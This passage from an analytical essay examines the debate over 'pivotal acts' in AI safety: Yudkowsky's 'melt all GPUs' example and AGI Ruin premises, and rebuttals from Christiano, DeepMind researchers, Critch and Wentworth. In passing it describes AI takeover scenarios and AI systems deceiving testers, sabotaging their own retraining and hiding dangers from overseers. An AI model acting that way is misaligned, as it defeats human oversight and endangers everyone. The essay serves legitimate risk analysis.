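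The strawberry problem measures how well people can direct such an AI. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, though not necessarily the molecular level, and then stop. Nobody knows how to do this today, so the AI would have to be capable enough to invent new biotechnology or nanotechnology. The task involves almost no ethics, so it isolates the more basic question of whether the makers of a very capable AI can point it at one particular result. The AI has to stop because one that cared too much about the strawberries might take over more and more laboratories to make sure they matched, or get rid of anyone who might eat one.

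People around MIRI contrast "strawberry alignment" with "CEV alignment", which means aligning an AI well enough that it could safely carry out something like coherent extrapolated volition. They regard the first as vastly easier, and as similar in difficulty and kind to what an AI would have to do to protect humanity from other AIs. Unlike the strawberry task, though, protecting humanity might involve opponents, such as the owners of a banned data centre, who could hide or fight back. A solution to the strawberry problem would also protect nobody until someone used it to build an AI and carry out a pivotal act.

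### MIRI's 2017 strategy

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the institute's senior staff now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had previously believed. One reason was that AI research had become visibly more exciting and better funded. In *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), the institute started from a good long-term future and reasoned backwards to what would have to happen first:

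1. Humanity works out what the best long-term future would be, and brings it about.
2. Before that, it needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement, and to solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
3. Before the stable period, someone has to end the "acute risk period", in which anybody who works out how to build AGI could destroy the world soon afterwards.
4. Ending that period takes some new technology that reduces the risk.
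5. The likeliest way to get the technology in time is to have a task-based AGI do a fairly small set of scientific and engineering jobs.
6. The developers should give this AGI only the abilities that those jobs need. MIRI called the result a "minimal aligned AGI".

The remaining steps would require the developers to have a lead over other projects, a good understanding of their own system, and a design suited to alignment.

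This order postpones the question that coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to answer. MIRI now expected that anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision of the best future would make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the vision and in carrying it out. The first AGI only had to make the world safe enough for people to think the question through properly.

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI responded to readers who had misunderstood its list. MIRI explained that the list described what it would be least surprised to see in a world where things turned out well. At least two people had taken it as MIRI's plan for its own work, but MIRI was trying to help future developers choose designs that were easier to align, not to develop AGI itself. MIRI also explained that "minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" referred to the AI's abilities. At least two other people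 had read the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible and then deploy immediately.

MIRI did not say which technology would end the acute risk period. One reader asked what it was and guessed that the candidates included uploading and intelligence enhancement. Without an answer, outsiders could judge the plan's structure but not its most important step.

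### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky gave an example in one of the conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. Issa Rice's wiki quotes it as "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." As in the strawberry problem, the machines must do this one thing and nothing else. Yudkowsky wanted to suspend AGI development indefinitely, until someone deliberately allowed it to resume.

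In the comments, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a government to back the team, because otherwise the nearest authorities would arrest its members and seize the AI. He replied that melting all GPUs was an "unrealistic pivotal act" and that this was why he talked about it. He believed that every pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can respectably discuss in public, so any honest example would make someone indignant. With this one, he could reassure them that nobody would ever do it. He said that microscopic machines loose in the open air all over the Earth would be much harder to align than the easiest pivotal act he could see, which he did not name.

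*AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, gives the same explanation more carefully. Yudkowsky calls burning all GPUs a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need. If it were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the least demanding act that works, and he could not honestly disown it. He argues separately that no weak pivotal act exists, so the true requirement could not be much lower.

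Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment research. When somebody proposes a way to make an AI safe, he asks how it would help to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He says many clever proposals fail this test because the system they describe is either too weak to do that or too powerful for the proposal to keep it safe. His standard of success had fallen a long way since 2004, and he wrote that he would accept an AI that completed some pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

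Yudkowsky disowned the example as a plan each time he explained it. His stated reason was that the machines would be too hard to control. He did not say that destroying people's chips without their consent would be wrong, and in the 2021 comments he pointed out that a group with such machines could probably melt other things about as easily, or credibly threaten to. He therefore rejected the method but left open whether the act he had in mind would also be forcible. No one can check his claim that this act would be easier without knowing what it was.

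Yudkowsky also admitted that he had no realistic account of how anyone would get into a position to carry out a pivotal act. He could not see the owners of the big laboratories, or their governments, knowingly going along with one. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore, and he found even this easier to imagine than a safely aligned AI. The reader who had asked about governments doubted that Singapore would be enough, because Singapore would have just destroyed a great deal of other people's property and several much stronger countries would want to take the AI for themselves.

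Other commenters thought the act might not work for long, because ordinary processors can do much of what GPUs do and the chip industry would look for ways around the ban. Someone answered that a group with this much power could make further moves as needed. That may be true, but the single act would then become a worldwide policing operation with no fixed end, and the group would have to stay trustworthy throughout.

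### What each act needs, and whom it coerces

Yudkowsky's other two main examples, uploading researchers and enhancing human intelligence, require much less force.

| Act | What the AI has to do | Who is coerced | What happens to rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy all GPUs | Build microscopic machines and control them safely across the whole Earth | Every owner of a GPU, and any government that wants advanced AI | They stop for as long as the machines keep working |
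| Upload fifty researchers | Build a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed, without simulating whole brains as tests | Nobody, if the researchers volunteer | They continue |
| Enhance human intelligence | Possibly nothing, though an AI could help with the science | Nobody, if the people enhanced volunteer | They continue |

The uploading AI works on one device at a site its operators control, so its task is closer to the strawberry problem than to hunting for chips around the world. It still needs advanced nanotechnology, and its operators need a way to tell whether an upload is the same person or a subtly damaged copy. If the copies are good, a two-year lead over the next project would give each researcher 20,000 subjective years. That is much more than the decades or centuries of unhurried research mentioned on Arbital.

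Uploading fifty volunteers coerces nobody at first, but the rest of humanity would depend on what those fifty decided to do with their advantage, and would have had no say in it. If the fifty solved alignment while careless projects were still running, they would have to either persuade those projects to adopt the solution or stop them, possibly by force.

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky agreed that enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier to build, but warned that enhancement might be no safer or easier than building Friendly AI. If the method only worked on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about twenty years to grow up and learn the field, and on his view of the race, other projects would not wait for them.

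## The argument for a pivotal act, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's argument for stopping every rival project runs through the first eleven points of *AGI Ruin*. Its steps, put in order, are:

1. An AGI that nobody has aligned kills everyone by default.
2. A project that makes its own AGI safe does not thereby stop the others.
3. So something must stop all the others before one of them builds an unsafe AGI.
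4. People cannot do this unaided, and no AI too weak to be dangerous can do it either.
5. So a strong AI that somebody has aligned must do it.

The argument depends on the claims that unaligned AGI is lethal, that a safe project does not by itself stop the unsafe ones, and that only an AI powerful enough to be dangerous could stop them. Critics have disputed each claim, and some also deny that the conclusion follows.

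### How lethal an unaligned AGI would be

Yudkowsky usually illustrates the danger with an AI that has only an internet connection. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture assembles into a microscopic factory, whose products copy themselves using sunlight and air, ride the jet stream around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

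*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter defence of the same view, adds that an AGI capable of scientific work would probably far exceed human intelligence immediately or very quickly. People would then have little time to study an AI that was dangerous but still beatable.

Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could try again after every failure. He worries about the "first critical try", the first time somebody runs an AI that could kill everyone, because if that AI has the wrong goal, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.

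Christiano (2022) replied a week later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* and accepted much of this. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control away from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they need not be ignorant when they make it, because researchers can reproduce the failures they fear in small models and learn a lot from trial and error. He also expects that by the time any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, weaker AIs will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research.

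Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, took a similar position in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Shah expects that people will foresee the problems and can work on most of them now, although he thinks some risk remains when AIs first become powerful enough to take over. Wiblin challenged this, and the two discussed why success in aligning current models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

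In April 2026, the LessWrong user lc checked Yudkowsky's list against the AI models of the time in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. lc still agreed with most of the list, but thought that the past four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Companies were already using AI heavily in their own research, and the sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky expected had not arrived.

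A commenter replied that danger may not rise steadily even if capability does. The risk could stay close to zero for several versions and then rise steeply once a model could deceive its testers and tamper with the training of its successors. Another commenter reported that Christiano himself now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The evidence of gradual progress up to April 2026 does not include any models capable of taking over, which are the subject of most of this disagreement.

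The argument still holds if the premise is weakened from "lethal by default" to "a good chance of catastrophe", because a good chance of extinction is a strong reason to act. But the weaker premise lowers how much risk anyone should accept to carry out the act.

### Whether somebody has to stop the other projects

Christiano agrees that one safe project does not stop the others, but he denies that this makes a pivotal act necessary and calls the notion "misguided". He argues that a developer could use an aligned AI to do alignment research that other projects could adopt, or to produce a convincing demonstration of the danger. The developer could also use it to reduce what Christiano calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively, such as badly secured computers and profitable work that no machine is doing yet. If aligned AIs had already secured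 the computers and taken the work, an unaligned AI would have fewer ways to grow.

Whether this kind of defence would work depends on how far the first dangerous AI is ahead of everything else. In Yudkowsky's scenario, microscopic weapons kill everyone in the same second, so a world full of slightly weaker aligned AIs would lose. Christiano expects the abilities needed to build such weapons to develop over years, and many AIs to approach them at about the same time, so the defenders would have similar tools. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that a majority of Friendly AIs could keep a few hostile ones in check, provided that no AI could win alone.

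Governments are another source of restraint. Christiano points out that a laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively they would respond. Fear of that response could deter a laboratory from attempting a pivotal act, and could also deter a reckless project if governments understood that the project threatened them.

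The world might not recognize the danger in time. Christiano concedes that there may be no strong consensus about it until AI already poses a meaningful risk of extinction each year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he thought humanity had a 50% chance of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident. Deterrence is also least useful against developers who believe their system is safe, because they don't expect to do anything that a government would punish.

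A defender of the argument can add that holding projects back does not stop them. Yudkowsky says that if the large developers all agreed to wait, they would only postpone the deadline. lc disagrees about how much time governments could gain, and thinks existing governments could prevent the development of leading models for more than two years if they were serious. Training such a model has become far more demanding since 2022, and producing and deploying one depends on close cooperation between hundreds of thousands of people. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky was talking about much longer periods, and that somebody in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually succeed. Both may be right, in which case the value of the delay depends on what researchers can do with it.

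#### How close the rivals are in late 2026

The gap between the leading developers and the rest affects how much time there is to stop anyone. One way to measure this gap uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anybody with suitable hardware can run and modify the models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

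Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A high score on a public test may partly reflect training on its questions, so the three-month estimate may understate the gap. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

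All these figures are well below the two years that Yudkowsky allowed in 2022 for five other groups to catch up with the leader. None of the models measured is known to be able to destroy the world, and the gap may be different when some model can. If it is similar, the figures strengthen the claim that one safe project does not stop the others. The leader's caution would protect people for only a few months, and nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

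There is also less time to stop everyone. *AGI Ruin* places the pivotal act in the period when the number of groups with AGI is "few or one". With a gap of three to ten months, the leading group would have to establish that its AI was safe, decide how to use it and finish the act before the next group was ready. The leader would also be less likely to have the overwhelming advantage that the act requires. Close competition therefore makes stopping the other projects more urgent but also harder for any one project. Such competition also fits Christiano's expectation that the first dangerous AI will appear alongside many others of nearly equal ability.

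### Why a weak AI might not be enough

The most distinctive claim in Yudkowsky's argument is that there are no weak pivotal acts. A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out, and that would prevent every other project from destroying the world.

He starts from the fact that nobody can stop the other projects today. Their owners don't want to be stopped, and are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. To change this, an AI would have to do things its operators could not have worked out themselves. But an AI that can outwit or overpower the operators' human rivals can probably do the same to the operators.

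"Burn all GPUs" fits this pattern closely. The AI that does it would need to be smart enough to build nanotechnology and have permission to build it, and Yudkowsky considers such an AI dangerous enough to kill everyone. He compares running it to running a nuclear reactor, which is safe only if its designers got everything right and its operators keep it that way.

Yudkowsky argues that a laboratory could not escape the problem by giving its AI only the one skill it needs. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, he says, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue ones. He also thinks that an AI trained on small, harmless tasks could invent nanotechnology only if its abilities extended far beyond those tasks, and its good behaviour would then have to extend equally far. The laboratory could not practise on the real task either. He writes that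 it would not get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice".

#### Help that does not require overwhelming force

On this reasoning, power is a single quantity, so any AI with enough of it to save the world also has enough to end it. lc objects that persuading policymakers to halt AI progress, or helping to align the next generation of AIs, requires different skills from killing everyone. An AI might be very good at finding evidence of danger and still be unable to take over anything.

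Suppose, for example, that a laboratory used a limited AI to check a stronger one for signs of deception, and found clear evidence that the stronger AI was planning to sabotage its own retraining. Governments could inspect that evidence and act on it. They already have courts, police and armies, so the limited AI would only need to help convince them to act. Christiano grants that a policy strict enough to help would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

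Yudkowsky dismisses proposals of this kind as too weak. He gives the example of an AI that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he says would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's laboratory six months later, or an open-source group a year later. This is a fair reply to a plan that only produces better-informed readers, but it is less convincing against one in which better-informed governments close laboratories. To reject that plan, he needs a separate claim that governments will not act even on good evidence, or will act too late. When MIRI later supported a treaty, it assumed that governments at least could act in time.

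#### Whether dangerous skills come as a package

The comparison with red and blue cars has also been partly tested. By 2026, AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training exercises for particular skills. lc observes that this training improves a model's chosen skill much faster than its other skills. lc concludes that Yudkowsky was wrong on the point that matters here, because companies could train models to spot cheating by other models, or to check whether a model describes its own actions accurately, without teaching them to take over the world.

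One commenter thought the evidence went against lc's view, because the skills that companies had trained most successfully, software development and AI research, are among those a cautious person would most want an AI to lack. The commenter argued that specialised training might improve one skill slightly more than the others, but that large gains come from making a model better at everything. Another reader leaned towards lc's view, and had come to expect slightly slower progress because the newer training methods had improved skills they didn't target so little. None of them had the companies' internal figures on how much training in one skill improves the others, which would help greatly to settle the question.

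Christiano predicted in 2022 that early AI systems would carry out impressive technical projects by combining many abilities, each learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback. He expected them to work in large collaborations that at first included many people. lc thinks this describes the AI of 2026 well. If nanotechnology came out of such a collaboration, people would see many of the intermediate steps, and no single AI would have to go straight from harmless exercises to a world-changing invention.

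The period in which such systems are both useful and safe could still be short. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that the hard part is stopping at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people. Progress might be gradual and predictable up to that point and then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupted it. Any plan to use the AI's research for defence depends on being able to stop there for a while.

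#### Whether people could check the plan

Even a dangerously strong AI might be usable if people could check its plan before it acted, but Yudkowsky doubts that they could. He holds that an AI whose actions in a given field people can fully understand in advance is much weaker than they are in that field. Christiano considers this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research. lc adds an example from computer security, where as of April 2026 models could search through far more code overnight than lc could, yet did almost nothing that lc would not understand if they explained it.

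A commenter replied that a plan to burn all GPUs would be much harder to check. People might need months or years to understand the design of the microscopic machines. They would also have to make sure the machines attacked only GPUs and not people or the AI's own off switch. If the AI were trying to deceive them, it would choose a design whose dangers they were likely to miss. With rivals a few months behind, the leading group might not have time for a year-long check.

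Yudkowsky's reasoning is therefore strongest when the AI has to defeat unwilling opponents with an invention that nobody else understands, and much weaker when the AI helps people do things they could already do if they agreed to.

### Whether the act would buy enough time

Even if only a strong, aligned AI could stop the other projects, it wouldn't follow that anyone can build one. Yudkowsky says that nobody is on course to do so, and his reasons for expecting an unaligned AGI to kill everyone are also reasons to expect that the AI meant for the pivotal act will be unaligned. Christiano finds it odd to prefer this route to ordinary political influence when, by Yudkowsky's account, building the AI runs an overwhelming risk of destroying the world. He says the preference requires extreme confidence about the details of policy, and that Yudkowsky does not seem to know enough about government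 to justify that confidence. Defenders can reply that building the AI, though a very bad option, is still the best one if all the others are worse.

The act might also succeed but leave the group behind it with less time than they expected. The LessWrong post on pressure from inside the winning project, now called *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, gives an example with very generous assumptions. A group of researchers repeatedly enhances its members' intelligence, testing each new method on only a quarter of them in case of side effects. The group then builds a limited AI that uploads everybody, removes all danger from competitors and gives them unlimited time to think.

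The most recently enhanced members now notice that the latest method has changed their values. The others could discover this at any time and vote to exclude them from all further decisions. These members, the most capable in the group, therefore have a reason to launch a permanent, world-governing AI immediately, and they are probably good at persuading the rest. They choose a popular proposal for the AI's goal, one that nobody has examined closely.

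In a second example, without enhanced minds, the public controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority in a referendum can launch its permanent successor. One side has enough votes today but loses some every year as the population's values change, so it may decide to launch while it still can.

Haste would be dangerous because a proposal can look good for years and still have a terrible flaw. The post cites a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which a simulated parliament represents everyone's wishes. This version gave extra influence to people who value hurting others, and although the proposal was well known, nobody noticed the mistake for a long time. The post argues for more study of such goals today and does not claim that a shutdown would be useless. Still, the examples suggest that the emergency might not end when competition does. The more likely the people who carry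 out the act are to rush, the less valuable the act is.

In 2021, a commenter on *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* asked whether anything other than solving alignment would count as pivotal. If not, the commenter suggested, the argument amounts to saying that people should consider dangerous ways of solving alignment because they can't find a safe one. Yudkowsky does count some acts that leave alignment unsolved, as his example of fifty uploaded researchers shows. But the value of these acts depends on the work that follows, and none of the argument's five steps is about that work.

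### What DeepMind's alignment researchers thought

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collects the opinions of eight team members on every claim in *AGI Ruin*. The table counts the views in their written comments on the claims that matter most here. Not everyone commented on every claim.

| Claim | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
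|---|---|---|---|
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Building only a very weak system is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| There are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| An AI performing a pivotal act must be capable of killing everyone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The team listed the need for a pivotal act among the four claims it disagreed with most. It accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a small number of people would do so through one discrete, unilateral action. The respondent who mostly agreed with the claim thought that "act" sounded too much like a single fast move, and that a strategy people could understand and carry out at a human pace was probably enough. One respondent who marked the claim unclear said that humans could end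 the danger without an AGI. Another disliked the framing and thought that whether a pivotal act was needed depended on how well people could cooperate.

One respondent who strongly disagreed rejected Yudkowsky's picture of a few people responsible for saving the world. The respondent argued that only a few people want to build an extremely ambitious AGI, and that most of the world would rather have many limited systems that still produced a lot of wealth. In the respondent's view, the best use of an advanced AI would be to improve regulation, explain the risks or advance alignment research.

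Three of the four team members who commented on weak pivotal acts agreed, with conditions, that there are none. Two agreed only if the act was a discrete, "gameboard-flipping" one or had to prevent every other AGI from coming into existence, and the third added a caveat about cooperation. They mostly accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning about what such an act would take, but the team as a whole doubted that anybody needs to perform one. A team member later explained that the disagreement was mainly factual, because most of them thought the world was unlikely to need a discrete action by a small group. They also objected to the effects of planning for a pivotal act.

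The survey covered only eight people at one company, and they spoke only for themselves. It also mixed two questions, because respondents often accepted a claim but disagreed about how much it added to the danger. Its organiser later guessed that the team's views had stayed about the same or moved slightly further from Yudkowsky's. The organiser also felt more hopeful about global cooperation than a year earlier.

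### How the answer depends on the alternatives

The survey identified a disagreement between Yudkowsky and many of his critics over whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. It uses numbers the present author chose for illustration, and it assumes that each project's risk in each year is independent of all the others.

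Suppose five projects remain, and each has a 3% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. Humanity survives ten years only if all five projects avoid catastrophe every year, which means getting through 50 separate risks. The chance of that is 0.97 to the power 50, or about 22%.

Now suppose that one group can attempt a pivotal act that has a 60% chance of working, ends all further risk if it works, and kills everyone if it fails. The chance of survival rises to 60%, so on these assumptions the act is the better choice, even though it has a 40% chance of causing the disaster it was meant to prevent.

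But if regulation could cut each project's yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance of surviving ten years would be 0.995^50, or about 78%, and the act would be the worse choice. The two options are about equal if regulation cuts the yearly risk to 1%.

| What happens | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 22% |
| A pivotal act with a 60% chance of success ends all further risk | 60% |
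| The same act holds for five years, after which five projects resume at the old risk | 28% |
| Regulation cuts each project's yearly risk to 1% | 61% |
| Regulation cuts each project's yearly risk to 0.5% | 78% |

If the act only buys time and nobody uses that time to make AI safer (third row), its advantage over doing nothing shrinks from 38 percentage points to 6.

The result also depends on the assumption that the projects' risks are independent. Projects that copy each other's methods will probably make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a year that is safe for one project is safe for all five, so humanity faces ten separate risks instead of 50. The chance of survival with no intervention is then 0.97 to the power 10, or about 74%, and doing nothing is better than the act. Real projects would fall between this extreme and full independence.

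A defender of the act can object that the comparison assumes regulation will be effective. If governments might fail to agree, leaving the world with its original 22% chance, trying for the stricter regulation beats the act only if it has at least a 68% chance of succeeding. Somebody who thinks the chance is much lower could accept this arithmetic and still choose the act. The group could also try regulation first and keep the act in reserve, but with five projects each carrying a 3% annual risk, every year of waiting would bring about a 14% chance of catastrophe.

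The 60% assumption is generous, since Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AGI built with existing techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. If the act's chance of success were below 22%, it would do worse than every other option in the table, including leaving all five projects alone.

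## The objection that planning such an act does harm

These figures assume that the five projects stay equally dangerous whether or not somebody is preparing to shut them down. Critch gave reasons to doubt this in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022. He argued that a group planning to shut down its rivals by force would start doing damage years before it had an AGI, even if it never acted.

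Critch objects to plans to build or maintain an institution that will one day use AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. He calls an action forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The institution might use its AGI to hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or to run tiny robots that find and wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone. It could also generate media campaigns that get competitors shut down by legal means, or demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to close "or else". Uploading fifty volunteers would not be forcible in this sense, so the objection doesn't apply to every pivotal act on Yudkowsky's list.

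### Inside the project

Critch first argues that the project needs to recruit staff who will take, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Such people will find it hard to collaborate in good faith with neighbouring institutions, which will notice and stop wanting to help. Losing that goodwill harms the laboratory even if the act itself doesn't require it. For example, if the laboratory discovered that a common training method produces deceptive models, it would want other laboratories to believe its warning.

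He also expects trouble among the staff. An "us against the world" attitude is hard to keep up in a growing organisation, where people don't all know each other and some leave for other institutions. Colleagues may see a new employee who questions the plan as an outsider, or as too caught up in external politics, and may start to wonder who would defect when the time came to carry it out.

If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it to "finally make a difference" before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves. Critch thinks this would make it hard to stop the team from acting rashly. The pressure would come at a very bad time, when the team also had to decide whether its AI was safe enough to use.

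These are predictions, and Critch doesn't support them with the history of any organisation that held such a plan. Armies and intelligence agencies have kept up adversarial missions for generations without collapsing, but they have legal authority, long careers to offer and ways to punish people who reveal secrets. An AI company whose engineers can move to a competitor next month is much less able to keep its staff together.

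### Among the rivals

The plan also gives every company more reason to hurry, because if one laboratory intends to close all the others, any company that comes second will be shut down. Critch adds that the companies would be racing for the chance to apply their own theories of how to make AI safe, as well as for some control over the future. A developer that sincerely believes that only its own approach to alignment is sound would therefore feel the pressure too, and might cut corners for what it considers safety reasons.

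Employees at other companies may also fear for their physical safety. Staff who change jobs can tell them that a competitor plans to break into their company's property, and an attempt to destroy only hardware might go wrong and injure people nearby. Critch expects this fear to make the other companies more desperate and more willing to take risks.

Perfect secrecy would prevent these reactions, but it would be hard to maintain while hiring dozens or hundreds of people who accept the plan. Partial secrecy might be worse than an open policy, because rivals would hear rumours but could not find out how far the preparations had gone.

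### The step Critch thinks is missing

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same argument for forcible shutdown. They started from two of Yudkowsky's premises, that unaligned AGI could kill everyone and that one safe project does not stop the others. They concluded that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to build weapons against the other projects' hardware.

He accepts both premises, but he would say that the world, rather than the first group, "allows" other projects to continue, because this wording includes everyone else who might stop them. He argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a group with an AGI doesn't have to use it directly to shut anybody down.

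The group could also start earlier. Critch thinks a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities, and can demonstrate them to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those people could then help bring in regulation. He doesn't want technology companies to leave regulation entirely to governments, but he sees many ways to regulate AI that don't need one company to do everything, or make all the judgement calls, at the last minute.

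Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks. The plan Critch rejects would have the laboratory keep this quiet and save the ability to use against its competitors. He advises showing the model to officials and outside experts while the laboratory still cannot stop anyone by itself.

#### Who meant it and who was joking

Critch was arguing against people he had repeatedly met at effective altruist and rationalist events, though he does not name them. They said that some AI laboratory should "just melt all the chip fabs" (the factories that make computer chips) as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, some replied that of course they didn't mean it. He presumes that some were exaggerating to make the conversation more fun. He wanted them to stop anyway, because a listener who can't tell that it is a joke may be badly frightened, especially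 as real AI systems become more powerful.

At least a dozen others were serious. When he questioned them, they said that the only moral thing for a laboratory to do was to shut down other AGI laboratories, and that it had to use force because otherwise nobody would shut them down. Most seemed not to have thought about what harbouring such an intention for years would do to a laboratory.

Critch did not believe that most people in either community held this view, and he wrote that the successful AI companies did not seem to share it. His count is good evidence that some people sincerely held the view in 2022, but it covers only people he happened to meet, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of effective altruists or rationalists did.

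### Emergency tools in other hands

Critch supports some plans for shutting down AI by force. He agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear device that people could deploy quickly and widely to ruin electronics with a burst of energy called an electromagnetic pulse. He much prefers this to explosives or brainwashing campaigns, which do far more collateral damage.

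He rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these tools, partly because invading other people's property is risky and threatening no matter who does it. If an AGI carries out the operation, or even just recommends it, people also have to worry that the AGI is deceiving them or is misaligned in some way they don't understand. He also objects that the intention itself causes racing and fear before anyone acts.

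This division of labour would remove much of a company's motive to race, provided that the people holding the tools were not also competing to build AGI, as a government might be. If one country stockpiled pulse devices for use against irresponsible AI projects, its adversaries might expect to be targets, hide their data centres and speed up. Critch's own example of an irresponsible nation would involve an attack on another state's territory. Countries could then come to fear each other in the way he describes companies doing, unless many countries controlled the tools together. He took up the idea of many institutions sharing the task two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

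### Whether anyone else can be persuaded

Critch calls it a fallacy to assume that a laboratory must do everything itself. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered the alternative, but they imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. Telling them that shutdown is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. As the reader wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this account, the two sides agree about the logic but disagree about how likely evidence is to persuade global institutions to act.

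A commenter on this pessimistic side of the thread also agrees with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action has bad effects, and adds that it may be especially unwise to urge such action on laboratories over which the speaker has little influence. Doing so could cause the harm that comes from talking about the plan, with very little chance that anyone would carry it out well.

Another reader thought that even supporters of a pivotal act would give it a low chance of success, but would give regulation an even lower one. The reader suspected that the libertarian background of some of the field's founders contributed to this pessimism about regulation, and wondered whether governments were really as slow and incompetent as people assumed. The reader also asked Critch to write out the "many viable options" for regulation he had mentioned, since the post doesn't describe them.

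#### Wentworth's challenge

In a LessWrong discussion archived as *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, John Wentworth doubted that governments could regulate AI usefully, because they had failed at the seemingly easier task of banning gain-of-function research, even after the COVID-19 pandemic made the danger of a new virus obvious. Gain-of-function research gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people.

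Wentworth argued that an opponent of unilateral pivotal acts could claim that such an act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it. Otherwise, the opponent had to claim that aiming for a unilateral act would not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for a joint one. He assumed that most critics meant the second, and complained that Critch had listed difficulties with acting alone without trying to show that they were as great as the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together.

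Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without the intentions that come before it. He argued that nobody can build a project capable of an invasive pivotal act without greatly frightening other laboratories and institutions. Wentworth said he had already taken that into account. In his view, aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for other people's reactions, and this far outweighs every other consideration.

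Wentworth is right that a list of costs can't settle a choice between two plans. But his own claim of two orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred, is extremely strong. Even if a laboratory acting alone were certain to succeed, he would have to put a joint effort's chance of success at 1% or less. If the laboratory had a 10% chance, the joint effort would have at most 0.1%. One example of governments failing to regulate a dangerous technology is not enough to support a chance that low.

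Within a year of this exchange, the United States began denying advanced AI chips to China, which showed that a government could intervene in the industry on a large scale. But it acted mainly to stay ahead of a rival, whereas Wentworth doubted that governments would cooperate to prevent a disaster.

#### What the laboratory would do next

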